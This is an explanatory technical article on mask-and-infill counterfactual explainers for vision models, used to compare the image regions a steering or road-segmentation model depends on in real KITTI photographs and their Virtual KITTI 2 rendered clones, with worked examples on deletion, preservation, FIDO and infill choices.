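# Comparing the image regions a vision model depends on across two domains by mask-and-infill counterfactuals

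## What does it mean for a model to depend on the same regions in two image domains?

Vision models are neural networks that take an image and return an output such as a class label, an outline of the drivable road or a steering angle. Developers of automated vehicles test these models heavily in simulation because a simulator can stage situations that are rare or dangerous on a real road. The results apply to the road only if the model responds to a simulated scene much as it would to the real one. One way to check this is to see whether the output depends on the same regions in both images. Mask-and-infill counterfactual explainers find these regions by replacing parts of an image with plausible content and observing how the output changes.

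A steering model might return an angle of five degrees both for a photograph of a road bending gently to the left and for a simulator's copy of the same view. In the photograph, the angle depends on the painted lane edges, so it changes when they are removed but not when the skyline is altered. In the simulated copy, removing the lane edges has no effect, and the angle depends on the outline of the buildings against the sky. If an engineer then uses the simulator to test how the car copes with worn lane markings, the simulated car will steer well because the model never used the markings there, but the real car might steer badly.

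The case is invented, but the literature has similar ones. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering model that outputs the same angle while its reliance shifts from lane boundaries and road texture to sky artefacts or background structures. An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), gives a starker example, in which a model outputs a 20-degree left turn because of a pedestrian in the real image and because of a road sign in the synthetic one. Both examples are illustrations meant to motivate a measurement. Only *Quantifying Fidelity*, which first appeared as a preprint in December 2025, makes that measurement with masks and infill; *Mechanism Parity* alters pixel values directly.

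An image domain is a family of images with a common origin, such as photographs from a car's camera or the output of one renderer. A matched pair consists of two images of the same scene and viewpoint, one from each domain. The frozen model is the vision model being examined, whose weights and preprocessing stay fixed throughout; the driving papers call it the system under test. The definition includes preprocessing because it determines what the network receives. For example, *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) examines a steering network that takes images of 200 by 66 pixels. Each 1248-by-376 frame is therefore shrunk considerably, and a different resizing rule could blur away a thin lane marking.

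A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered to test whether the change affects the model's output. The mask-and-infill method makes one using a mask and an infill. The mask assigns each pixel a value from 0 (keep) to 1 (replace), with values in between mixing old content and new. The infill is the content that replaces the masked pixels. In the example, a mask with ones along the lane edges and an infill of plain asphalt turn the photograph into one of an unmarked road. The explainer uses such trials to build a decisive map, which records how strongly each region affects the output and often averages several runs. A model depends on the same regions in two domains if the decisive maps of matched pairs have high values in the same places.

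### Four ways to compare a pair

An analyst with a matched pair can compare the pixels of the two images, the model's internal activations, its outputs, or the decisive regions. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) gives exact definitions for the first three. The definitions use a scenario description, which lists attributes with their values (a car close ahead, a car far ahead, rain), and the set of all real images that fit it. A synthetic image *s* is faithful at a given level if at least one real image *r* in that set meets that level's condition. In the table, *f* is the model, *f*ₗ gives its activations at layer *l*, and the analyst chooses the distance *D* and the tolerance ε separately for each row.

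| Level | What must be close | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input-value fidelity | the images themselves | D(s, r) ≤ ε |
| Latent-feature fidelity | activations at every selected layer | D(fₗ(s), fₗ(r)) ≤ ε for each selected l |
| Output-value fidelity | the model's outputs | D(f(s), f(r)) ≤ ε |

No one has every real image that fits a description, so in practice the search for *r* is limited to a collected dataset. The smallest distance found there may be larger than the true minimum but never smaller, and Cheng and colleagues accept this error as the cautious one. The definitions also let a synthetic image pass at different levels by matching different photographs. With a matched pair, *r* is always the partner image, so every level uses the same photograph.

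Pixel comparison needs no model, which is both its advantage and its weakness. Cheng and colleagues prove that close pixels guarantee close outputs only if the model's output stays within tolerance for every image within a certain radius of *s* (local robustness) and *r* lies inside that radius. Neural networks often fail this condition. Adversarial images, for example, differ from an original so slightly that a person sees no change, yet the network's output changes completely. A rendered road could look flawless and still carry a faint texture that changes the steering angle. Pixel comparison can also err in the other direction, by penalising a wrongly coloured hedge that has no influence on the angle.

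Activations are closer to the model's workings, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that similar features suggest a similar decision mechanism. But similar features don't guarantee similar outputs, because later layers can magnify a small difference. They also don't show which features the output depended on. The network in the running example may represent road, cars, trees and buildings similarly in both images, so that thousands of activations agree, while the few that determine the angle come from the lane edges in one image and the skyline in the other. Averaging over the whole layer hides this difference. Safaei and colleagues later found that such latent distances are at most weakly related to distances between decisive maps.

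Comparing outputs detects any change that affects the result. For steering, Safaei and colleagues score the agreement between two predicted angles as exp(−5·|θᵣ − θₛ|), where θᵣ and θₛ are in radians. Identical angles score 1, and angles 0.02 radians apart, a little over one degree, score about 0.90. For models that mark out the road, they divide the area where the two predicted regions overlap by the total area the two cover. The running example scores 1 on the steering measure because its two angles are identical, but many different ways of processing a scene can produce the same angle, and the measure cannot distinguish them.

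Decisive regions are meant to fill this gap. *Quantifying Fidelity* adds them to the older pixel and output conditions. It accepts a synthetic image if some real image satisfies those two conditions and the distance between the two images' decisive maps, called Decisive Feature Fidelity (DFF), is also within tolerance. The paper drops the latent condition, arguing that DFF is a more specific test of the mechanism. However, DFF measures the model only through the explainer's maps, so randomness in the explainer can affect the result. If the explainer is run twice on one photograph with different random choices, it might mark the left lane edge the first time and the right one the second time. The two maps would then differ although neither the image nor the model had changed.

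DFF also measures only whether the model depends on the same regions in both domains, not whether it should depend on them. A steering model that followed the skyline in both domains would produce two nearly identical maps and a low DFF, but it would be dangerous on the road. The fourth level of fidelity in Cheng and colleagues, safety-aware fidelity, is similar in that it requires only that the outputs on the two images raise the same safety concerns. A detector that misses the same nearby pedestrian in both images satisfies it, and the simulator has done its job because the virtual test reveals a fault that exists in reality. A generator that botches the contour of a pedestrian 200 metres away in slow traffic can still satisfy this level while failing on pixels or outputs, because the error has no important consequences.

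Every level except the first depends on both the image and the model. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of synthetic versions of 90 KITTI photographs to reduce inconsistent detections. For images derived from the CARLA simulator, the best setting differed among the three object detectors they tried. They searched a coarse grid and did not test on held-out scenes, so the particular settings mean little, but a simulator that suits one frozen model may not suit another.

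### Changing the image and reading a gradient

Many explainers produce heatmaps from gradients. The gradient of the steering angle at a pixel is the rate at which the angle changes as that pixel gets brighter. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, without running the model on an altered image. The heatmap can mislead where the model's response has levelled off. If the lane edges in the photograph are so distinct that making them a little fainter doesn't change the angle, the gradient there is close to zero and the heatmap stays dark, even though removing the edges would change the angle substantially.

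A counterfactual test alters a region, runs the frozen model on the altered image and records the new output. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use two similar seabirds to show what this adds to an ordinary attribution map. A map for a crested auklet might highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak, much of which the bird shares with a red-faced cormorant. Their method looks for the fewest regions of the auklet image that must take on features from a cormorant image before the network's prediction changes, and it finds the beak. The method is related to mask-and-infill but takes its replacement from a second image. Both must keep the change small, because replacing the whole image would change the output without showing which regions the model depends on.

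Safaei and colleagues chose a counterfactual explainer because it offers evidence from intervention and because, in their view, it avoids known weaknesses of saliency maps such as inconsistency. The second reason is weaker, because they also list noise in the explainer as a threat to their study's validity and average maps over several seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices of a run) to reduce it.

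The two follow-ups, *C-DFF* (October 2026) and *Mechanism Parity* (November 2026), also intervene on the image, but they use a pixel-perturbation explainer with no mask or infiller. The explainer adjusts pixel values by gradient descent to push the model's output towards a target, while a penalty keeps the adjustment small. The size of the adjustment at each pixel becomes the decisive map. Although gradients guide the search, it differs from a gradient heatmap because it produces an altered image on which the model's output can be observed.

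Any such test shows only how the output responds to one kind of replacement. Replacing the lane edges with clean asphalt may change the angle, while replacing them with a strip of shadow may not, because the shadow runs along the same line. Redundant evidence can also mislead the analyst. If the model can read the bend from either the lane edges or the kerb, removing only one changes nothing, and an analyst who tested single regions would wrongly conclude that the model depends on neither. The driving study *C-DFF*, by Safaei and colleagues, describes its map extractor as an approximation and "not as a ground-truth causal oracle". Their *Mechanism Parity* declines to treat the map as proof of a structural causal model, a complete account of which variables determine which others and how.

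### KITTI and its rendered clone

The driving studies take their matched pairs from two linked datasets. KITTI is a widely used collection of real driving recordings, with benchmarks for tasks such as object detection and tracking. Virtual KITTI 2 (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) recreates five of KITTI's videos in the Unity game engine, with a virtual camera that follows the path of the real one frame by frame. *Learning Scene Dynamics from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) describes the five scenes as a crowded urban area, two busy intersections, a long road through forest and a highway. For their first study, Safaei and colleagues matched real and virtual images by scene, camera and frame number, using the "clone" rendering, which imitates the original light and weather, and obtained 2,126 pairs.

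The clones are good copies when judged by model outputs. Cabon and colleagues ran an object tracker on the five real videos and on their clones, and its average accuracy score was 91.5 per cent on the real videos and 91.2 on the clones. They had chosen the tracker's settings separately for each pair of videos to score well on both, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. In a second experiment, tracking on seven other real videos scored 83.9 per cent with a detector fine-tuned on the real videos, but 71.5 with one fine-tuned on the clones. The rendered images evidently differ from the real ones in a way that matters to a network learning from them, but neither experiment shows where in the image the difference lies.

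Matching frames one by one also doesn't align them perfectly. If an object sits a few metres off in the clone, or a frame comes a moment late, the evidence moves to other pixels even if the model relies on the same object. This misalignment inflates the measured difference, so Safaei and colleagues treat pairing quality as a first-order requirement. For the November 2026 benchmark, they used only the 950 pairs whose image dimensions matched.

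### When the two images should match

Strict matching is the right aim when the simulator is supposed to reproduce a particular scene, so that conclusions from the simulated run hold for the real one. This is the purpose of the clone variant, and of a regression test in which engineers replay a recorded drive after an update. If the steering model uses lane edges on the recording and the skyline on the replay, the replay has failed even if the steering angles match.

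Other simulations depart from the real scene on purpose. An engineer may move a vehicle, inject a hazard or change the weather to see how the model performs. Safaei and colleagues call this counterfactual stress testing, where "counterfactual" refers to the scene and not to the explainer. Virtual KITTI 2 can be used for such tests because it includes versions of every sequence in fog and rain, at other times of day, and with the camera turned by 15 or 30 degrees. In Cabon and colleagues' tracking test, the fog version lowered the accuracy score by 79.6 percentage points and the rain version by 16.5. A decisive map that stayed the same in thick fog would be suspicious, since the distant lane edges are no longer visible and a good model has to rely on something else. Turning the camera changes every object's position in the image, so the maps will differ even if the model uses exactly the same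 objects.

Safaei and colleagues propose two looser uses of decisive maps for stress tests. An analyst can compare altered scenes with one another, for instance as fog thickens in small steps, and look for abrupt jumps in what the model relies on. Or the analyst can require that the evidence stay within a range established over many images, rather than match the evidence from any single photograph.

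## How does a mask-and-infill explainer search for the decisive regions of one image?

A mask-and-infill explainer makes each trial image from the original image x, a mask m and an infill. The value of every pixel in the trial image x′ is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · infill

where, as before, 0 keeps a pixel and 1 replaces it. If a painted lane edge has a brightness of 0.8 and the infill is asphalt with a brightness of 0.3, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675, a slightly faded line.

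The explainer has to find a good mask without trying them all. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 50,176 ways to keep some and replace the rest. The usual solution is to start from one mask and improve it in small steps:

1. Give starting values to a coarse mask, for example one of 28 by 28 cells.
2. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image and smooth the boundaries between cells.
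3. Produce the infill and combine it with the original image.
4. Run the frozen model on the result.
5. Compute a score from the model's output and from penalties on the mask's size and roughness.
6. Change every cell slightly in the direction that improves the score, then return to step 2.

After a few hundred rounds, the final mask serves as the map of decisive regions.

The direction in step 6 comes from a gradient. A small increase in the mask value at a pixel changes that pixel by the increase times (infill − x). The effect on the output, per unit of mask value, is therefore the model's gradient at that pixel times (infill − x), and the effect of a coarse cell is the sum over the pixels it covers. The explainer recomputes this gradient on every altered image. The gradient at a lane edge grows once the edge is faint enough to affect the angle, so the explainer can find edges that a gradient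 heatmap leaves dark. However much the model depends on a lane edge, the search can miss it if the infiller paints it back in, because infill − x is then close to zero and masking the edge barely changes the output.

### The original method and its penalties

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced this kind of search for image classifiers. Earlier methods covered one fixed patch at a time, which can miss regions that matter only in combination. A mask over the entire image lets the search change many regions together. In its basic form, the search looks for the mask that minimises

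p(x′) + λ₁ · Σ m + λ₂ · Σ |∇m|^β

where p(x′) is the probability that the classifier still gives to the original class, and |∇m| is the difference between neighbouring mask values. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties, and β sets how heavily large jumps count. (Fong and Vedaldi write the mask the other way round, with 1 for keep, so their size penalty applies to 1 − m.)

The λ₁ term is the sparsity penalty, which stops the search from replacing the whole image. A pixel belongs in the mask only if replacing it lowers the classifier's probability by more than it raises the penalty.

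The term with λ₂ is the total-variation penalty, which penalises ragged masks. Suppose a mask replaces 100 pixels, and every border between a replaced pixel and a kept one adds 1 to the penalty. A solid block of 10 by 10 pixels has 40 such borders, while 100 scattered pixels have 400. The sparsity penalty is the same for both masks, but the total-variation penalty is ten times as large for the scattered pixels.

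This matters because scattered or finely shaped masks can make a network misclassify an image without removing any evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup until the classifier no longer recognised it. In another, the search should have found a pole, but it left the pole intact and cut sharp shapes into the sky. Such masks work like adversarial images, because the pattern they add causes the error. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi also use a coarse mask, which can't draw fine patterns, and a random shift of up to three pixels at each step, which disrupts any pattern that works only in one exact position.

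In their main experiments, they explained the classifier GoogLeNet in 300 steps, with λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. They enlarged the 28-by-28 mask eightfold in each direction. The infill was a blurred copy of the image, and the mask value set the blur at each pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. They started the search with a central disc just large enough that blurring it caused 99 per cent of the drop in score from blurring the whole image.

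Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) found in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that smoothing with a strong total-variation penalty can erase real signal along with the artefacts. A coarse grid can also obscure real signal. On the 200-by-66 input of the steering model in the driving studies, cells eight pixels wide would give a grid of about 25 by 8, so a distant lane marking would share its cell with plenty of bare road.

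Anyone can test a map by making the edit it implies, which is an advantage of the method. Another explanation method highlighted the back bumper in a picture of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the classifier's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting that answer. Blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered the probability significantly.

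### Removing the evidence or keeping only the evidence

Fong and Vedaldi define two objectives for the search. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the output. The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that sustains the output when the infill replaces everything else. The two objectives can produce different maps from the same model and image.

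Suppose a classifier detects whether a road bends to the left, and its image has four regions: lane edges, kerb, skyline and hedge. The classifier can detect the bend from either the lane edges or the kerb, and it ignores the other regions. Its score is 3 if at least one of those two regions remains and −3 if both are replaced. The penalty is 1 for each replaced region under deletion and 1 for each kept region under preservation. The search minimises the loss in both cases.

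| Regions replaced | Score | Deletion loss (score + regions replaced) | Preservation loss (−score + regions kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Lane edges | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Lane edges and kerb | −3 | **−1** | 5 |
| Kerb, skyline and hedge | 3 | 6 | **−2** |
| Lane edges, skyline and hedge | 3 | 6 | **−2** |
| All four | −3 | 1 | 3 |

Deletion marks both the lane edges and the kerb, because the classifier's output changes only when both are removed. Preservation marks just one of them, and it could be either, because each is enough to keep the output. If the classifier needed both regions at once, deletion would mark just one of them and preservation would mark both.

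The two readings are easy to confuse. Fong and Vedaldi describe the parts found in their comparison, such as the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of the truck, as "minimally sufficient". But their standard setting was deletion, which shows that the classifier fails without the face. It doesn't show whether the face alone would be enough.

Chang and colleagues compared the deletion and preservation objectives on photographs and saw more artefacts with deletion. They attribute this to deletion being too easy. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 wrong answers, and any meaningless pattern that raises one of them counts as success, whereas preservation has to sustain one particular class. They used preservation for the rest of their experiments.

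*Quantifying Fidelity*, the one driving study that uses masks and infill, follows the deletion idea. Safaei and colleagues describe their explainer as searching for the smallest change that would affect the model's output, with infill from a learned model of images. They give its settings only in their code repository. Chang and colleagues' finding is a reason to check such maps for artefacts, but it may not fully apply here, because a steering angle can only move left or right and cannot switch to one of 999 other classes.

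### FIDO: a probability for every pixel

Fong and Vedaldi's mask can take any value between 0 and 1, which works well when the infill is a blur. A generative infiller, a model trained to complete pictures, needs each pixel to be either missing or available as context, and a pixel that is 40 per cent replaced is neither.

Chang and colleagues solved this with FIDO ("fill in the dropout region"), which searches for the probability θᵤ that the infill will replace each pixel u. To make a trial mask, FIDO tosses one weighted coin per pixel, so the mask contains only zeros and ones. The tosses are independent, so the mask follows a factorised Bernoulli distribution. The infiller then completes the missing pixels from those that remain.

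The search depends on what the classifier would output if a region were hidden. Chang and colleagues define this as the classifier's average output over all plausible contents of the region, given the rest of the image. Computing the full average is infeasible, so FIDO estimates it by sampling contents from the infiller.

FIDO measures the classifier's confidence by its log-odds,

s(x′) = log p(x′) − log(1 − p(x′)),

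which keeps changing when the probability is almost 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks negligible as a probability but moves the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. With a mask value of 1 for replace, the two objectives become:

- deletion: minimise the expected value of s(x′) + λ · Σ m;
- preservation: minimise the expected value of −s(x′) + λ · Σ (1 − m).

The expectation is over the coin tosses and the sampled infills. The FIDO paper is inconsistent about what a mask value of 1 means. Its composite formula uses 1 for keep, but its penalty terms fit a mask that uses 1 for replace. An implementation that follows both literally would reward a deletion search for replacing the entire image.

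A coin toss has no useful gradient, because a small change in θ usually leaves the result at 0 or 1. FIDO therefore uses a smooth substitute during the search, the Concrete distribution. For each pixel, the computer draws a random number v between 0 and 1 and sets

m = σ( [log(θ / (1 − θ)) + log(v / (1 − v))] / T )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature T is 0.1. With θ = 0.5 and v = 0.45, the mask value is about 0.12. If θ rises to 0.6 and v stays the same, the value becomes 0.89. Most values still land near 0 or 1, but they now respond smoothly to θ, so a gradient can pass through the mask. The price is some bias, since the gradient belongs to the smoothed problem and only approximates that of the real coin toss.

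The algorithm starts every probability at 0.5. In each round, it draws a batch of masks, samples the infills, runs the classifier on the resulting images and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. Chang and colleagues ran 300 rounds, which took about a minute per image on one GPU. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps because their gradients were too noisy. The researchers also kept both older safeguards: a coarse grid of 56 by 56 probabilities, enlarged to 224 by 224, and a total-variation penalty of 0.01.

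The final probabilities form a map that shows how likely each pixel is to be replaced under deletion, or kept under preservation. A cut-off at 0.5 turns either map into a definite region. The region need not match an object. For example, FIDO's map for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, included part of the net around it.

To find out whether the probabilities were worth the trouble, Chang and colleagues gave the older search the same generative infiller. They had to choose a cut-off at which a partly masked pixel counted as missing, and the results depended heavily on that choice. They drew a box around each map and counted an error when it overlapped poorly with the human-drawn box around the object. Across eight cut-offs on 1,000 images, the error rate ranged from 57.5 to 90.2 per cent, against 52.1 for FIDO. A human-drawn box is a weak standard for what a classifier uses, as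 the net around the tench suggests, but the sensitivity to the cut-off is a problem under any standard. (Most of the paper's other comparisons concern the choice of infiller.)

### The four regions again

The road-bend example is small enough to run FIDO by hand. Let each region have one probability of replacement. The score is −3 only if the infill replaces both the lane edges and the kerb, which happens with probability θ(lane) × θ(kerb). The expected deletion loss is therefore

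3 − 6 · θ(lane) · θ(kerb) + θ(lane) + θ(kerb) + θ(skyline) + θ(hedge).

At the start, all four probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is 3 − 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The slope for the lane edges is 1 − 6 × θ(kerb) = −2, so raising that probability reduces the loss. The kerb has the same slope. The skyline and hedge have a slope of +1, because replacing them adds to the loss without reducing any other part of it. If each step moves each probability by 0.1 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss, and keeps it between 0 and 1, the search goes as follows.

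| Step | Lane edges | Kerb | Skyline | Hedge | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The search reaches the best deletion mask from the earlier table, but it would have failed if every probability had started at 0. The slope for the lane edges would then have been 1 − 6 × 0 = +1, because removing them achieves nothing while the kerb remains. The same would have been true of the kerb, so the search would have stayed at the empty mask. Chang and colleagues chose a starting probability of 0.5 because it sped up convergence and avoided trivial solutions like this one.

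Preservation gives less consistent results. With perfectly equal steps, the chances of keeping the lane edges and the kerb both rise towards 5/6 and stop there, but this balance is unstable. If the lane edges are at 0.85 and the kerb is at 0.80, the lane edges have a slope of −0.2 and keep rising, while the kerb has a slope of +0.1 and falls. The search ends up marking only the lane edges, or only the kerb if the numbers are swapped. Independent coin tosses can't represent "either of these will do". Since random sampling creates the small initial difference, the answer can vary from one run to the next.

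### From class labels to steering angles and road outlines

A classifier changes its decision when another class overtakes the original one. A steering model has no such boundary, and almost any edit moves its angle slightly. Whoever runs the explainer must therefore decide how large a change counts and in which direction. With s(x) as the predicted angle and δ as the chosen change, the deletion search can minimise

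(s(x′) − [s(x) + δ])² + λ₁ · Σ m + λ₂ · Σ |∇m|^β.

If the model steers five degrees to the left and δ is three degrees to the right, the target is two degrees to the left. For preservation, the search would replace as much of the image as possible while keeping the angle at five degrees to the left, within a chosen tolerance.

These choices affect the map. The evidence that keeps the car from steering further left may be in a different place from the evidence that keeps it from steering further right, so reversing δ can move the decisive region. A very small margin is easy to reach with an irrelevant change of texture, while a very large one may be impossible to reach with any plausible infill. The squared error also penalises overshooting. If removing the lane edges swings the angle far past the target, the search may only fade them, although removing them completely would be a clearer demonstration.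 A penalty that drops to zero once the angle has passed the margin avoids this.

A model that outlines the road returns a value for every pixel, so the explainer must first reduce these values to one number. The 2026 driving papers use the average probability that a pixel belongs to the road or to a lane line. This average is simple but misses changes that cancel out. If the predicted road shrinks on the left and grows equally on the right, the average stays the same although the car now has a different area to drive in. Measuring the overlap between the old and new outlines would detect the change.

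The same margin can also require very different changes for different outputs. If the road fills 30 per cent of an image, lowering the average road probability by 0.1 removes about a third of the predicted road. If lane lines fill only 2 per cent, their average probability can't fall by 0.1, so the explainer would have to raise it by making the model predict lines where there are none. The resulting map would show where the model can easily be made to predict a line, which may not be where it detected the real ones.

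### The explainer without a mask

The pixel-perturbation explainer in *C-DFF* and *Mechanism Parity* starts with a copy of the image, x_cf, and adjusts its pixels to minimise

(s(x_cf) − s_target)² + w · mean|x_cf − x| + λ · TV(x_cf)

where TV is total variation. The middle term is the penalty on the size of the change. For the decisive map, the explainer averages the absolute change at each pixel over the three colour channels.

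Safaei and colleagues run the search for 80 steps on the steering model and 60 on the two outputs of YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable area and the lane lines. The weight w starts at 0.1 and rises halfway through to 0.5 for steering and 0.3 for YOLOP, so the search can mask more of the image at first to change the output and is then pushed to mask less. The smoothness weight λ is 0.001.

This test uses a pixel-perturbation explainer, which changes the image differently from mask-and-infill. Replacing the lane edges with asphalt produces a scene that could exist, and the effect on the angle is easy to interpret. The pixel-perturbation explainer can set pixels to any values within the valid brightness range, and its penalty favours small changes, so it tends to find the places where a slight alteration shifts the output most. It has no infiller to keep the result plausible. The total-variation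 term smooths the altered image, but it applies to the whole picture, including edges that were in the original. In principle, the explainer can reduce its penalty slightly by softening a sharp edge that doesn't affect the model's output. This effect may differ between a photograph and its rendered copy, because their edges may not be equally sharp.

In *Mechanism Parity*, the target is 0.1 away from the model's output on the unaltered image. The explainer accepts every step at which the output has changed by at least 0.08, which is 80 per cent of that distance, and returns the accepted image with the smallest average alteration. The rule as printed tests only the size of the output change, so a step that moved the output away from the target by 0.08 would also qualify.

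If no step qualifies, the explainer uses the one that changed the output the most. A run whose largest change is 0.03, for example, still produces a map, and nothing in the map distinguishes it from one whose run reached 0.08. Safaei and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so readers can't tell how many of their maps come from searches in which no step qualified.

In their earlier paper, *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues checked 50 runs for each model on synthetic images. They called all 150 runs valid, meaning that the optimisation finished without a numerical failure and produced a finite map. They also measured how far the final output was from the target, using a margin of 0.1 and a diagnostic threshold of 0.08.

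| Model | Valid runs | Median distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 100% | 0.404 |
| YOLOP, drivable area | 100% | 0.00145 |
| YOLOP, lane lines | 100% | 0.00883 |

The median run ended very close to the target for both YOLOP outputs, but for steering it ended about five times as far away as the diagnostic threshold. At least half of the 50 steering runs ended 0.404 or more from the target. Safaei and colleagues do not report how far the target was from the output on the unaltered image, so we can't tell from the median whether the searches overshot, moved the wrong way or barely moved from a distant start. They treat the final distance from the target as a secondary diagnostic, but it directly affects what the steering maps mean.

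A counterfactual explanation claims that if certain regions had been different in a particular way, the model would have given a particular other output. The evidence is the model's output on the altered image. If that output is not the one claimed, the map shows only where the optimiser changed pixels before it stopped. It may still resemble a map of sensitive pixels, but it doesn't identify a change that was sufficient to produce the target output. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter standard that is common for classifiers and measures validity by the flip rate, the share of altered images on which the prediction changes.

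Failed searches are especially a problem when comparing matched pairs. If the search succeeds on the photograph but fails on the rendered copy, only the photograph's map shows a change that produced the target output, so the distance between the maps partly reflects how hard the optimisation was. Recording the output of every run and excluding pairs in which either run missed the target would remove this problem, but it would also exclude the images on which the model's output is hardest to change.

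### Edits towards a named class

Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the gradient of the frozen model can steer the image towards a chosen class. The result is more specific than that of deletion because it shows what would have to change for the model to call this jay a bulbul.

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows an earlier method changing the prediction from jay to bulbul by altering the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so no one could tell which change had mattered. The paper's own method fixes a region in advance. The new image must receive the target class, and every pixel outside the region must stay unchanged. Confining one edit to the head and another to the body then gives two separate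 explanations, each with a known location.

Their generator starts from the image with the region masked, so it has the intact surroundings as context from the beginning. It can also start from a partly noised version of the original content, which produces subtler edits. A user can draw the region by hand, or an algorithm can choose it from a gradient-based attribution map. In their example, the algorithm sums the attributions in cells of 16 by 16 pixels and selects the strongest cells until they cover 5 per cent of the image. Summing over cells keeps the region compact, whereas selecting individual pixels scattered it across the image.

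This method takes the region as an input, while Fong and Vedaldi's search and FIDO produce it. The method therefore can't replace a mask search for finding decisive regions, but it could test a region that such a search has found. If an analyst suspects that a model's answer depends on the lane edges, editing only those edges shows whether changing them is enough to obtain the other answer.

MaskDiME lets the region move during the edit. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed region handles changes of shape poorly, such as when a face starts to smile. At every diffusion step, their method computes the classifier's gradient on the current estimate of the clean image and allows changes only where the gradient is strongest, usually the top 10 per cent of pixels. A second, smaller mask inside the first controls which pixels carry over into the next clean estimate. The method needs no extra training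 and runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline.

Guo and colleagues also tested it on street scenes from BDD100K, a collection of driving images, where the classifier chooses between going forward and slowing down. These scenes are closer to the driving studies than the bird images are, but the output is still one of two classes. A version for steering would need a target angle and a margin instead of a class.

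In both diffusion methods, the frozen model's gradients help determine what appears in the altered region. An infiller that only completes the picture doesn't use those gradients. A gradient-guided edit that changes the output from "forward" to "slow down" might add a pedestrian to a stretch of empty road. This would show that the model responds to pedestrians there, but not that the empty road was the reason it had output "forward".

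## What should replace the masked pixels?

A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so every mask needs an infill, and the infill can distort the map in two opposite ways. A crude infill adds an artefact, such as a hard edge or a strange texture. If the artefact changes the model's output, the map marks an unimportant region as important. A strong infill can restore the object that the mask removed, which leaves the output unchanged and makes an important region look unimportant.

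A simple sum shows how large these errors can be. Suppose that removing a region perfectly would change the steering angle by *a* degrees. The infill restores a share *r* of the removed evidence, and its artefacts change the angle by another *b* degrees. If these effects simply add up, the explainer measures

(1 − r) · a + b.

In the running example, let *a* be 4 degrees for the lane edges and 0 for the hedge, which the model ignores.

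| Infill | r | b | Measured effect of lane edges | Measured effect of hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 0 | 0 | 4.0° | 0° |
| Grey block | 0 | 1.5° | 5.5° | 1.5° |
| Inpainting that rebuilds most of the line | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4° | 0° |

Filling the hedge with a grey block makes it look relevant. Inpainting the lane edges removes nine tenths of their measured effect, so a search with a sparsity penalty might leave them out of the mask.

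### Constant colour, blur and noise

The simplest infiller paints all masked pixels one colour, usually the average of the training images, which is close to grey. This removes all detail inside the region but leaves its outline, which may be enough to identify the object. It also creates edges that were not in the scene. In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a grey patch over part of a freight car in a photograph lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003, so judged by these two trials, the background matters more than the car.

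One problem with filling masked pixels with grey is that an image full of grey blocks resembles other things. Agarwal and Nguyen classified 100,000 partly greyed images made from 200 photographs, and about 20.5 per cent were labelled jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When an inpainting network filled the gaps instead, the labels were spread almost evenly.

A constant colour can also hide the model's dependence on a region if it matches the pixels it replaces. Average grey may be close to the colour of asphalt, so masking a stretch of road with it would change the image very little. The same grey against the sky could look like a building.

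Blur removes fine detail, such as a thin lane marking, but keeps large shapes and colours, so a red car becomes a red smear in the same place. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 images completely, using the same 10-pixel standard deviation as Fong and Vedaldi, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. On images like these, a deletion search can blur the whole image without removing the evidence for the correct class.

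Noise destroys shapes and colours but adds sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels. When Chang and colleagues ran Fong and Vedaldi's search with random colours, the maps contained odd lines away from the object. With blur, the maps contained small isolated patches. Chang and colleagues suspect that such infills fool the edge filters in the network's early layers.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared how thoroughly four infills remove an object. They used a segmentation network to outline each bird in 1,000 photographs, filled the outline in each of the four ways, and ran a classifier on the results.

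| Infill | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting network | 8.9% |
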